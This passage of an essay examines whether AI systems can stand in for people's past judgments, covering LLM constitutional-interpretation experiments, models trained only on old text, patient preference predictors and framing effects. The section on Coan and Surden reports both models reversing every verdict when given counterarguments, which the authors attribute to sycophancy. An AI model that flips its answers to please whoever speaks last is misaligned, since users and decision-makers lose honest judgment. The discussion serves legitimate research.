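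Every prompt told the model it was a Supreme Court justice and asked for a three-page opinion that began with a clear yes or no. The opinion had to reflect the law as of June 1, 2022, a few weeks before the abortion ruling. One prompt named no method of interpretation. Another asked for the liberal living constitutionalism of Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. The other two asked for "original-public-meaning originalism", but only one explained what that involves.

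The explanation follows the legal scholar Lawrence Solum. Under this approach, the original meaning often leaves a question open, and a meaning counts as settled only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognized it. Questions without a settled meaning fall into a "construction zone", where the judge may consider precedent, the structure of government, prudence and moral reasoning.

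Both models gave the same answer to every prompt:

| Method in the prompt | Are all bans before viability unconstitutional? | Should the Court overrule *Grutter*? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Living constitutionalism | Yes | No |
| Originalism, without explanation | No | Yes |
| Originalism, with explanation | Yes | Unclear |

The last answer is unclear because the article contradicts itself. Its table has both models overruling *Grutter*, while its discussion has them keeping it.

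Replacing living constitutionalism with originalism changes the question, not just the framing, so a model that gave the same verdict under both might be ignoring its instructions. The two originalist prompts are harder to classify. They name the same theory, and Coan and Surden note that sophisticated academic originalists accept the main premises of the longer one, yet the prompts produced opposite verdicts on abortion. Telling an enforcer to follow the original meaning is therefore not enough to settle the case. The 75% threshold is also a choice. Solum suggests that the right threshold lies between 60% and 90%, and nobody can poll the public of 1868, when the states ratified the amendment at issue in both disputes.

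The verdict on admissions under the short originalist prompt may have little to do with what the amendment meant in 1868. Coan and Surden describe a fairly strong academic consensus that affirmative action is compatible with the amendment's original public meaning, but both models ruled against it. They suggest that the models may have associated originalism with political conservatism. In that case, the models were predicting how judges who call themselves originalists tend to vote, much as simulated Republicans stuck to the position expected of their party. This is only a guess, and Justice Clarence Thomas, an originalist, argued against the consensus view in the real case.

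### Changing the verdict by arguing with it

Coan and Surden then gave each model standard counterarguments to its verdict. After a ruling in favour of abortion rights, for instance, they pointed out that the Constitution never mentions abortion, that state legislatures have more democratic legitimacy than judges, and that abortion was widely illegal when the states ratified the amendment. Both models reversed their verdicts in all eight cases.

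Coan and Surden attribute the reversals to sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. A good judge may also change her mind after hearing a good argument, but the models changed their answers whichever side they had started on, so the quality of the arguments can't be the whole explanation.

The prompts probably encouraged this. The published example gives only one side, asserts that abortion is "not a right deeply rooted in American history and traditions", and ends by telling the model to rewrite its decision. The result suggests that whoever speaks last to an enforcer may have a large advantage, but Coan and Surden did not test whether weak arguments, or a bare request to reconsider, would have had the same effect.

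They present the exercise as an illustration, not a robust experiment, and the models are now more than two years old. Newer models may hold their position better, given how little rewording affected GPT-5's insurance verdicts. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5 and three other recent models on every case argued on the merits in the Supreme Court's 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, though the usual metrics overstated how well they did. But those predictions were about living judges and could soon be checked against their rulings.

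The choice of method will matter at least as much with better models. Models improve partly by getting better at following instructions, so a stronger model should more faithfully apply whichever theory the prompt names.

### The judgment moves into the prompt

Coan and Surden conclude that handing a constitutional question to a model only moves the moral and political judgment involved to other decisions, such as which model to use, which method to name and which counterarguments to include. They call this the "law of conservation of judgment".

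When a prompt doesn't specify a method of interpretation, the model still applies one. The Third Amendment forbids the government to house soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), Coan and Surden asked ChatGPT and Claude whether it also stops a state governor from moving in uninvited, without telling them which method to use. ChatGPT read the words literally and answered that it does not, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude answered that it does, because the amendment's purpose is to protect homes from government intrusion.

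The "law" is an argument that a small simulation could illustrate but not prove, and Coan and Surden admit that the analogy with physics is rough. They also accept that some cases are easy because text and precedent leave little to decide. The argument is convincing for hard cases. In practice, a judge who prefers original meaning usually has to defend that preference in a published opinion, while someone who types it into a prompt may never have to explain it. *The Dead Law Theory* traces the problem to originalism itself, arguing that it was already a way of simulating meaning before anyone used a machine for it.

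### What a modern model cannot forget

Instructions also can't change what a model was trained on. Coan and Surden asked for the law as of June 2022, but Claude 3 Opus came out in 2024, so its training data may well have included both real rulings. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove such hindsight. They compare the model to a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938, who can't forget the war and the Holocaust that followed. *TimeCapsule* (2026) says that a modern model playing a Victorian has to suppress its knowledge of the twentieth century.

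Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested how well a model can imitate writing from the past. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue each passage in the same style. For comparison, they trained a small model, GPT-1914, only on books from 1880 to 1914. A separate model, trained to date texts, then estimated the date of each continuation.

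The researchers compared these guesses with those for the real books using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 when the prompt contained one example and 0.350 when it contained twenty, so more examples did not help. Most of GPT-4o's continuations sounded as if they came from the twenty-first century.

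Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of examples, worked much better. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002 after fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages from the period. But a model that only guesses dates may rely on superficial features of style, so Underwood and colleagues also asked human experts.

The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently around 1914. An encyclopedia entry placed Alsace in Germany, for example, and the writer of another text from 1913 imagined a colourful sunrise on the Moon, because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without air. The models answered questions based on these passages. In one test, experts judged whether each answer was plausible for 1914. In another, a new group of experts tried to pick out the genuine passage from a set that also included three models' answers.

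| Source of the answer | Plausible for 1914 | Picked as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Real text from 1905–1914 | Not tested | 56% |

Fine-tuning helped a lot, but the experts still preferred the real text. Depending on the model, up to 20% of the untuned models' answers included a remark that revealed hindsight, such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliable simulation of the past may require training on period text from the start. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) also found that models trained from scratch on period text follow historical divisions more closely than fine-tuned modern ones.

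The experts often had to do research before they could judge an answer, and they struggled with questions such as "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" When shown the real passage, they failed to recognize it 44% of the time. People who supervise an enforcer a century after the signing may be no better at noticing that its simulated signatories hold modern opinions.

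### Models that have read nothing recent

Several groups have since trained larger models on old text alone. The best known is talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced TypewriterLM, a model of about 7 billion parameters trained on texts dated between 1700 and 1913.

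Keeping later knowledge out is hard. Libraries record wrong dates, and old books come with modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that the newest transcription software sometimes inserts modern facts when transcribing scanned pages. An earlier version of talkie clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the current one contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one of their leaks, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a long-running series that the catalogue had dated by its first year.

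The leaks seem to be small. Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 historical events and counted an answer as fully correct if it gave the right year and accurate details. No model gave fully correct answers for more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. But the models also did poorly on events before the cutoff. The chat version of talkie answered 34.5% of those questions correctly, and the better version of TypewriterLM only 6.2%. A model that can answer so little about its own period would probably fail to reveal much of what had leaked in from later. Leaked values would be worse for an enforcer than leaked facts, and Luo and colleagues warn that later social values could also leak in and would be difficult to detect.

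A newly trained model only continues text, so its developers must also teach it to answer questions. There were no sample chatbot conversations in 1930, so Levine and colleagues made their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter-writing. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie to produce answers that Claude rated more highly. In the last stage, talkie learned from conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this training inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. For example, a smaller version wrote in listicles afterwards.

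Luo and colleagues were stricter, training their model, TypewriterLM, only on answers whose words appeared in a particular old document, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". But Claude Opus wrote the first thousand or so questions to go with those answers, and the researchers trained another model on those questions to write nearly 290,000 more. A modern model therefore shaped TypewriterLM's examples of what people ask.

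### Period models against modern ones

Modern models have also become much better at imitating the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. The correct answers come from 187 texts of the time, chosen to avoid famous authors, whose work the models might have memorised. Each question specifies who should be answering.

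One question, for example, is how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. The prompt specifies the view of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, who credited the Indians themselves. A commission of the colonial government had written in 1882 that Macaulay's influence was decisive. People in the past disagreed about Macaulay, so a question about what they thought has no single answer unless it names which people.

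*Chronologic* measures two abilities, and the two kinds of model rank in opposite orders on them. The raw version of talkie was best at assigning a higher probability to the real answer than to several decoys. On questions that call for a short passage in a given voice, it preferred the real answer 24.9% of the time. Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model, did so only 8.8% of the time because it assigned a low probability to authentic old prose.

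When the models wrote the passages, the order reversed. On a scale where genuine passages average 90, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 and the chat version of talkie scored 32.9. GPT-4o, which had sounded so modern in the earlier study, scored 26.0. GPT-6 Astra's style also typically came within about four years of the date in the prompt.

The earlier conclusion that prompting doesn't work is therefore out of date for style. But *Chronologic* found that the best models still caricature the past, giving characters in nineteenth-century novels too many *thees* and *thous* and exaggerating women's piety. Models caricatured simulated voters in much the same way.

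Neither kind of model is ready to stand in for past generations. An enforcer would need to know how likely each answer was, because one plausible answer shows only that someone of the period might have said it. Judging likelihood is closer to what talkie does better, but the researchers concluded that no model yet scores well enough to support research that depends on it.

GPT-5.4 also used the description of the speaker. When the researchers gave it the right questions with the wrong speakers, its score for written passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3. That is still four-fifths of the original score, perhaps because the question alone reveals much of what a good answer needs.

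Models trained on old text still give answers that depend on how the prompt is written. The historian Benjamin Breen, in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), describes one such model, talkie, as floating in time. It answers in a Victorian voice when the question is written in an older style, and in a 1920s voice when the style is newer. Someone who wanted a more Victorian opinion could therefore get it by changing the style of the question.

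### Archives and minds

Some researchers in this field hope to survey people who have been dead for centuries. The psychologist Michael Varnum told Scientific American that he would love to have the kind of data from ancient Romans or Vikings that researchers collect from people today, and that models of their writings might provide it.

Thierry Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) that we cannot use these models to find out what past generations would have held. In his view, they reproduce the structure of the surviving texts, which depends on who could write, what kinds of text they wrote and what later generations preserved. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) agrees that nobody should treat such a model as a person drawn from a past population, and adds that digitisation and the selection of training data can make the bias worse.

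Poibeau proposes a ladder of claims that a historical model might support, from textual claims to discursive claims to population claims. For the river treaty of 1858, a textual claim might be that documents of the time usually mention "commerce" together with goods. A discursive claim might be that diplomats used the word more broadly than merchants did. A population claim would be that most Costa Ricans of 1858 thought the word covered passengers. A model trained on surviving documents can give fairly direct evidence for the textual claim, but the population claim also requires some reason to think that the documents represent the people who wrote nothing.

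A claim about original public meaning is a claim about the population, especially if a judge has to decide whether 75% of the public would have recognised that meaning. The objection is therefore very damaging to the use of such models in constitutional cases. It matters less for the intentions of the people who negotiated an agreement, because they are usually literate and often leave plenty of writing behind. But a negotiator's writing records only part of what that person thought, and the communities they signed for may have left much less. A model trained on a whole period also reflects the period better than it reflects any one person. To predict one negotiator's views, someone would have to add that person's letters and speeches to the prompt, which raises the same selection problems as any digital twin.

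### The choices that remain

Training a model on old text keeps out most later knowledge, so nobody can change its verdict by reminding it of what happened next. The model also uses words in their old senses without being told to, which makes some choices of method unnecessary. But a judge who consults such a model has already chosen originalism, because living constitutionalism requires knowing how society has changed, and the model lacks most of that information.

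Other choices are made in the training data instead of the prompt. The cutoff of talkie comes from US copyright law, under which works from 1930 had just entered the public domain, and its developers kept mainly to English because it is their native language. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from the collections of Harvard's library, with a bias towards American publications. The people who bought Harvard's books have therefore influenced the model's picture of 1913 more than anyone who writes a prompt for it. Göttlich and colleagues cite a warning that such models can reproduce colonial hierarchies in this way.

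A model trained on texts from the period is harder to manipulate than a modern model given instructions, because a party to a dispute can change a prompt in seconds but can't easily retrain a model to suit its case. The disadvantage is that the effect of a missing newspaper archive, or of Claude's preferences among answers, is almost impossible to see, whereas the other side can read a prompt and object to it.

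An AI that enforces an agreement might avoid some of these problems if it were a copy of the original system stored on the day of signing, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose. It could not know about later events, and its developers would not need to reconstruct the period from scanned books. The signatories could also inspect and question it before agreeing to rely on it, which nobody from 1913 can do with TypewriterLM. They would still be accepting its developers' choice of training data.

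Neither approach settles how to describe something new to a model that represents people who never saw it. Underwood and colleagues point out that there is no authentic conversation between a twenty-first-century questioner and someone from 1914, so any simulation of one has to compromise between the two periods. Suppose a judge asks talkie whether the police may search a smartphone without a warrant. Smartphones aren't in talkie's training data, so the judge has to explain them. She might describe a smartphone as a kind of telephone, and in 1928 the Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone line from outside a house was not a search. Or she might describe it as a locked desk full of private letters and photographs, which the Constitution's protection of "papers" seems to cover. Both descriptions are accurate, and talkie's answer could easily depend on which one she uses.

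## Predicting what incapacitated patients would choose

Every day, hospitals make judgments about what incapacitated patients would have chosen. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) describes a typical case. S, a married woman of 26, suffers severe brain damage when her heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, kept alive by a feeding tube. She left no advance directive, a document stating what treatment someone would want if they could no longer decide. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

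In many countries, a surrogate who decides for an incapacitated patient must use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) splits this standard into a counterfactual question (what would the patient have chosen?) and a moral claim (that choice should settle the matter). The main alternative, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), is the best-interests standard, under which the surrogate picks whatever most promotes the patient's overall well-being.

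### How often relatives are right

Researchers can measure surrogates' accuracy by asking healthy or competent people what they would choose in hypothetical scenarios and asking their surrogates to guess the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a ventilator for months, and the patient is unlikely to wake. The question is whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stops. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the combined results of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

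Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy overall. The second result is less certain. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), which puts median accuracy at 71%, lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

Even 68% may overstate what surrogates know about the individual. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates predicted whether a patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96% were right. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been slightly more accurate.

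Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule of this kind that uses no information about the individual patient. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if the treatment gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that they don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, who knew the patient, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

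### From similar people to the person

A better rule could take the patient's characteristics into account. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed one in 2014, the Patient Preference Predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), it would use large surveys to link treatment preferences to facts such as age, religion and education. If 90% of people similar to the patient would decline antibiotics in late-stage dementia, the patient probably would too.

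Critics objected that this treats a patient as a member of a demographic group. Earp and colleagues responded by proposing the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4), a digital twin for medical decisions. They would fine-tune a language model on the patient's emails, health records, conversations with doctors and questionnaire answers, and possibly on relatives' answers. A P4 might predict that S would have wanted long-term tube feeding, even though the older predictor might predict that most young women would refuse it.

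They argued that a P4 would only have to be somewhat more accurate than surrogates, whose accuracy they put at around chance. That standard is too low. Surrogates' accuracy may be around chance in cases where no treatment is medically better, but overall it is 68%, well above the 50% that guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question.

Early systems have predicted patients' choices about as accurately as surrogates do. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a prototype by Starke and colleagues that reached up to 70.6% accuracy. Two of the prototype's developers had earlier called the P4 proposal too optimistic. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng, 2026) reports about 70% accuracy for GPT-4. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then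 levelled off.

Earp and colleagues also cite the 85% that Park and colleagues first reported for their interview twins, and suggest that a similar figure in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is a normalised score, so it can't be compared directly with the surrogates' 68%.

*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, reports a higher figure of 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. Agreement is easier to achieve than prediction if people see the system's suggestion before they decide.

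The reliability of any such figure also depends on the number of patients tested. A trial with 12 patients, for example, could show that a method is workable, but not how accurate it is. Suppose the predictor is right 80% of the time on average in such a trial, and its accuracy varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The margin of error on the average is then about 9.5 points, so the true figure could be from about 70% to 90%. The lower end is close to surrogates' accuracy. A sample this small may also miss patients with unusual values, for whom a personalised predictor should be most useful. If one patient in ten has such values, a group of 12 has a 28% chance of including none of them.

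### Why reasons might help

A single answer on a form does not reveal how much of it came from the patient's values and how much from the form. Discussing many dilemmas might separate the two. A simple model of a patient's leaning on dilemma j is

leaningⱼ = v · xⱼ + fⱼ

where xⱼ describes the medical facts (pain, chance of survival, loss of independence), v is how much the patient cares about each of them, and fⱼ is the push from the wording. If every dilemma describes comfort care as "refusing treatment", f is always the same, and a predictor could mistake a dislike of the word "refuse" for a wish to live as long as possible. If the wording varies independently of the facts, the pushes tend to cancel out and the patient's priorities become easier to see.

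A patient's reasons for a choice provide information that the choice alone does not. If she declines a ventilator because her father spent his last months on one, that reason should also apply to a feeding tube. NUS Medicine's system is meant to learn how a patient's priorities, such as longevity, comfort and independence, shift between situations, and to point out inconsistencies for the patient to consider.

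This is a reason to expect less dependence on framing, but it doesn't show that the dependence is lower. Varying the medical facts doesn't help if the wording stays the same, and the wording may also influence the reasons people give. The predictor itself could be sensitive to framing, however well its developers interviewed the patient.

### The same care under two descriptions

Patients' stated choices change with how the options are described. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and their colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery was substantially more attractive to all three groups, including the doctors, when the figures gave the chance of living instead of the chance of dying.

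Hodges, Stoyanova and Galizzi (2023), in *End-of-Life Preferences*, asked 801 people in the UK what care they would want if they had no reasonable hope of recovery. They chose between comfort care, which would relieve pain even if it shortened their life, and prolonging life, even if that meant more pain. On a neutral form modelled on US directives, 84.1% chose comfort care. The share was 65.4% on a form modelled on the UK's, which introduced the same option with "I would like to exercise my right to refuse treatment".

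If the UK wording only pushes people away from comfort care, 65.4% of people would choose comfort care on both forms, 15.9% would choose longer life on both, and the other 18.7% would choose comfort care on the neutral form and longer life on the UK form. Suppose S was in the last group. A predictor trained on her answer to the neutral form would predict comfort care, and one trained on her answer to the UK form would predict life-prolonging care. Each would be right when tested on the form it was trained on. A perfect predictor of answers to one form would be right about answers to the other at most 81.3% of the time.

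Suppose developers train a predictor on the neutral form, and a doctor then asks it whether a typical patient would "refuse treatment". Its answer depends on how it handles the new wording. The last row below assumes that people's attitudes follow a bell curve.

| | Comfort care, neutral wording | Comfort care, "refuse treatment" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 84% | 65% |
| Predictor that ignores the wording | 84% | 84% |
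| Predictor that reacts as people do | 84% | 65% |
| Predictor that reacts twice as strongly | 84% | 42% |

In the last row, the recommendation changes from comfort care to prolonging life, although most real respondents chose comfort under either wording. An overreaction of about 1.7 times is enough to cross 50%. Park and colleagues' best-informed twins overestimated experimental effects by a median factor of 4.9, so this is a realistic risk, though nobody has measured it for this question.

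Hodges and colleagues' respondents were 34 years old on average and were imagining a distant situation, but serious illness does not seem to remove the problem. In *Structuring healthcare advance directives* (2023), Ye, Ma and colleagues gave different forms to 179 hospital patients in China with advanced cancer. When the form had life-extending care already ticked, 66% chose it, compared with 33% when comfort care was ticked. All of the patients could cross out the tick and choose something else. The order of the options had little effect on the general goal of care.

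Surrogates' answers also depend on how a choice is described, which matters if those answers become training data. Inarimori and Maeda (2026), in *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR*, asked people in Japan to imagine deciding whether doctors should try to resuscitate their elderly mother. 53% agreed to forgo resuscitation when the doctor mentioned that it might slightly prolong her life, compared with 79% when the doctor mentioned that it might add to her suffering. The two versions gave different information, so the gap is not purely a framing effect. When the doctor mentioned both facts and only their order varied, agreement was 73% and 76%, a difference that could be due to chance.

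Earp and colleagues accept that language models are susceptible to framing. They propose testing prompts systematically, training the people who write them and combining the answers to several prompts. They also point out that humans have the same weakness, which is a fair reply to anyone who would rather rely on relatives. But combining answers only dilutes the effect of the prompts' wording. It can't correct a bias introduced earlier by the form on which the patient first gave an answer.

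### Is a prediction a choice?

The most basic objection to these predictors is that respecting someone's autonomy means respecting decisions they made. S never decided anything about feeding tubes, and an accurate forecast does not change that. Some critics add that a machine cannot appreciate her reasons.

Earp and colleagues answer that medicine does not require relatives to understand a patient's wish. If a grandfather has told his family that he would not want treatment in a coma with little hope of recovery, they can respect his wish without understanding it. This answers the demand for understanding when the patient has expressed a wish, as the grandfather did. The harder case is a patient who never expressed one. There, the reply would have to be that a forecast based on her own words is more accurate than a relative's guess, which the early results don't yet establish.

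Some patients may also object to the method itself, for instance to a predictor that uses their social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people decide in advance whether to have a P4 and what goes into it. In their 2026 reply, they also welcome a suggestion that the P4 could fill in a draft advance directive for the patient to correct and approve. The patient would then be making the decision. But a completed draft is like a form with boxes already ticked, and patients in Ye and colleagues' study often left such boxes as they were, so the patient's approval would partly reflect the prediction it was supposed to confirm.

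*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that a predictor is unnecessary when the patient has left a clear statement and of little help when there is no relevant evidence. This dilemma is too simple, because much of the evidence about real patients falls between the two cases, such as a remark about a relative's illness or a decision about a different treatment. Still, the argument suggests that a P4's value depends on how well it generalises from partial evidence, which is what the digital twins did worst.

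It is also disputed what the P4 should predict. Earp and colleagues say it should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen otherwise out of irrational fear. On their view, a patient who always refused injections because needles terrified them should still get intravenous drugs. This is humane, but it weakens the evidence that the P4 is accurate, because the tests compare its predictions with what people actually choose. If the two differ, the developers could count the case as an error by the predictor or a lapse by the patient.

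### Deferring to the prediction

Doctors and families might treat a prediction as settling what the patient would choose. Earp and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that language models produce confident text whether or not the prediction is well founded. Critics add that a relative who disagrees may feel obliged to prove the system wrong.

As remedies, they propose displaying the system's uncertainty, keeping humans responsible for the decision and letting families ignore the output. They also think disagreeing with the prediction can be useful, because a relative who has to explain why it is wrong may notice that she is following her own wishes instead of the patient's. Making the tool optional helps a united family more than it helps S's divided one, because whichever side the prediction favours will want to use it. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced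 surrogates supported such tools, but many wanted to control how the tools were used, and some feared that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care.

In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose using the predictions to judge a patient's best interests. They argue that other people's data can help establish what would be good for a patient, even if predictions based on such data are unacceptable for substituted judgment. Best-interests decisions are common in intensive care, and predictions could make them more accurate, more consistent and faster. Using the tools in this less controversial role could also help developers learn how well they work.

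This largely avoids the objection about autonomy, because nobody has to present the output as the patient's own decision. It does less to prevent deference, because a busy doctor may rely just as heavily on a number that describes the patient's interests. Consistency also has drawbacks as well as benefits, since a hospital that asks the predictor the same slanted question every time will make the same mistake with every patient.

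### Asking while there is still time

Before an operation or in the early stages of dementia, doctors can ask a patient about the treatments most likely to come up. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing a predictor's answers with those of competent people, especially people about to lose capacity. Some patients can comment on the prediction after they recover, although illness may have changed their views. Developers can also learn from thousands of other people who have faced the same few decisions about ventilators, resuscitation and feeding tubes.

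An enforcer could question and test the signatories only while they are alive, but a long agreement will mostly apply after they have died. By then, disputes may arise that are unlike any earlier case.

Patients can also revise their earlier answers. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, a US government summary from 2002, describes older people who rated various conditions as better or worse than death. For four of the five most severe conditions, including coma, between a quarter and a third of those who had rated the condition worse than death rated it better than death at a later interview. A doctor can discover such a change by asking again, perhaps in different words. Once a signatory has died, the enforcer has only the recorded answers to the questions as the interviewer worded them.

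## Whether people have an answer that does not depend on framing

An older person who rates a coma as worse than death in one interview and better than death in the next may have changed her mind, or she may never have had a settled view and have worked one out each time from what the interviewer had just said. If signatories also lack settled views, a better simulation won't solve the enforcer's problem. Suppose a negotiator would have accepted surprise inspections described as a way to catch cheats, but refused the same inspections described as foreign officials arriving unannounced. A perfect simulation of her would do the same, so the enforcer would still have two answers.

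### How far wording and order move people

The best-known evidence that people's answers can depend on framing is the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, found that most people chose the certain outcome when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but most chose the gamble when they were described in terms of deaths. They found similar reversals in choices about money, including real money. They compare the effect to visual perspective, which can make a nearby hill look taller than a distant mountain. A surveyor can measure the actual heights, but it is less clear that a preference has a true value to measure.

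Framing also affects people who argue about such cases for a living. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In the first such problem they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths and 32% when it was about lives saved. The figures for the others were 83% and 43%. Because the wording was assigned at random, the gap implies that, apart from sampling error, at least 47% of the philosophers would have answered differently under the other wording.

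The same people also judged two versions of the trolley problem on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one version, someone diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, someone pushes a hiker into its path to save the five. People rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 on average (slightly good) when that version came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. The share who gave both actions the same rating was 24% when diverting came first and 45% when pushing came first. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else.

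Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long, but wording and order affected them just as much. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they had a stable opinion. Survey researchers have found that people who are sure of their views are harder to sway, and the groups of experts here were so small that a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Still, a signatory's claim to have a firm view is weak evidence that she would answer the same way under another wording. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that moral philosophers are susceptible to such effects.

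The evidence is mixed on whether signatories' general principles are steadier than their verdicts on particular cases, as an enforcer might hope. An earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), found that the order of the cases also changed which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Support for it was 62% after one order and 46% after the other. The later study did not reproduce this effect, finding 59% and 62% support.

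The disease problem may not measure framing. If people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", the two wordings describe different outcomes, and it makes sense to answer them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation because each person then answered a similar problem with the opposite wording, and those second answers were much closer to an even split. If the effect came only from what the words mean, it should have been the same the second time.

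### Answers made on the spot

A common explanation is that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, based on what the question brings to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this idea to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. They compared the harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, that the same person gave to two requests with different wording but the same meaning. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 under one phrasing and 0 under another. These figures come from only three pairs of requests, which the researchers themselves judged to be equivalent.

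Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish constructed preferences from non-attitudes, where a person answers without having a view. One rater scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. That person probably had no opinion of the reply for a simulation to recover. A constructed preference still carries some information. Someone who would choose A over B in three-quarters of contexts has a weak preference for A, and an enforcer could learn this by asking the question in many ways.

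Most opinions depend less on framing than the disease problem suggests. The senator's arguments changed people's opinions only slightly, and most people in the UK survey chose comfort care on either form. But people have usually had years to form a view on government spending or on how they want to die. The disputes that reach an enforcer will often concern things the signatories never thought about, so constructed answers are likely to be more common in those disputes.

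### What a fully informed person would want

Some philosophers have proposed a standard that could provide an answer independent of framing. Full-information theories hold that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by Connie Rosati, explains that this understanding has to be imaginative as well as intellectual. The informed version of the person acts as an "Ideal Advisor" to the actual one.

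The theory deals well with ordinary mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. Framing is harder to deal with because it can affect people who aren't missing any facts. Most of the philosophers in the later study already knew about framing effects. A fully informed negotiator would realise that saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die. She would then see that her two answers conflict, but she would not know from this which one to give up.

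Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two very different lives, the informed self has to know what living each one is like. If she lives them one after the other and remembers everything, her verdict depends on the order. A quiet life in a village may seem peaceful if it comes first and dull if it follows twenty years of diplomacy. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she remembers several people's verdicts on their own lives and still needs a way to weigh them against each other. Sobel's underlying objection is that the theory removes the limitations that shape what people are able to value.

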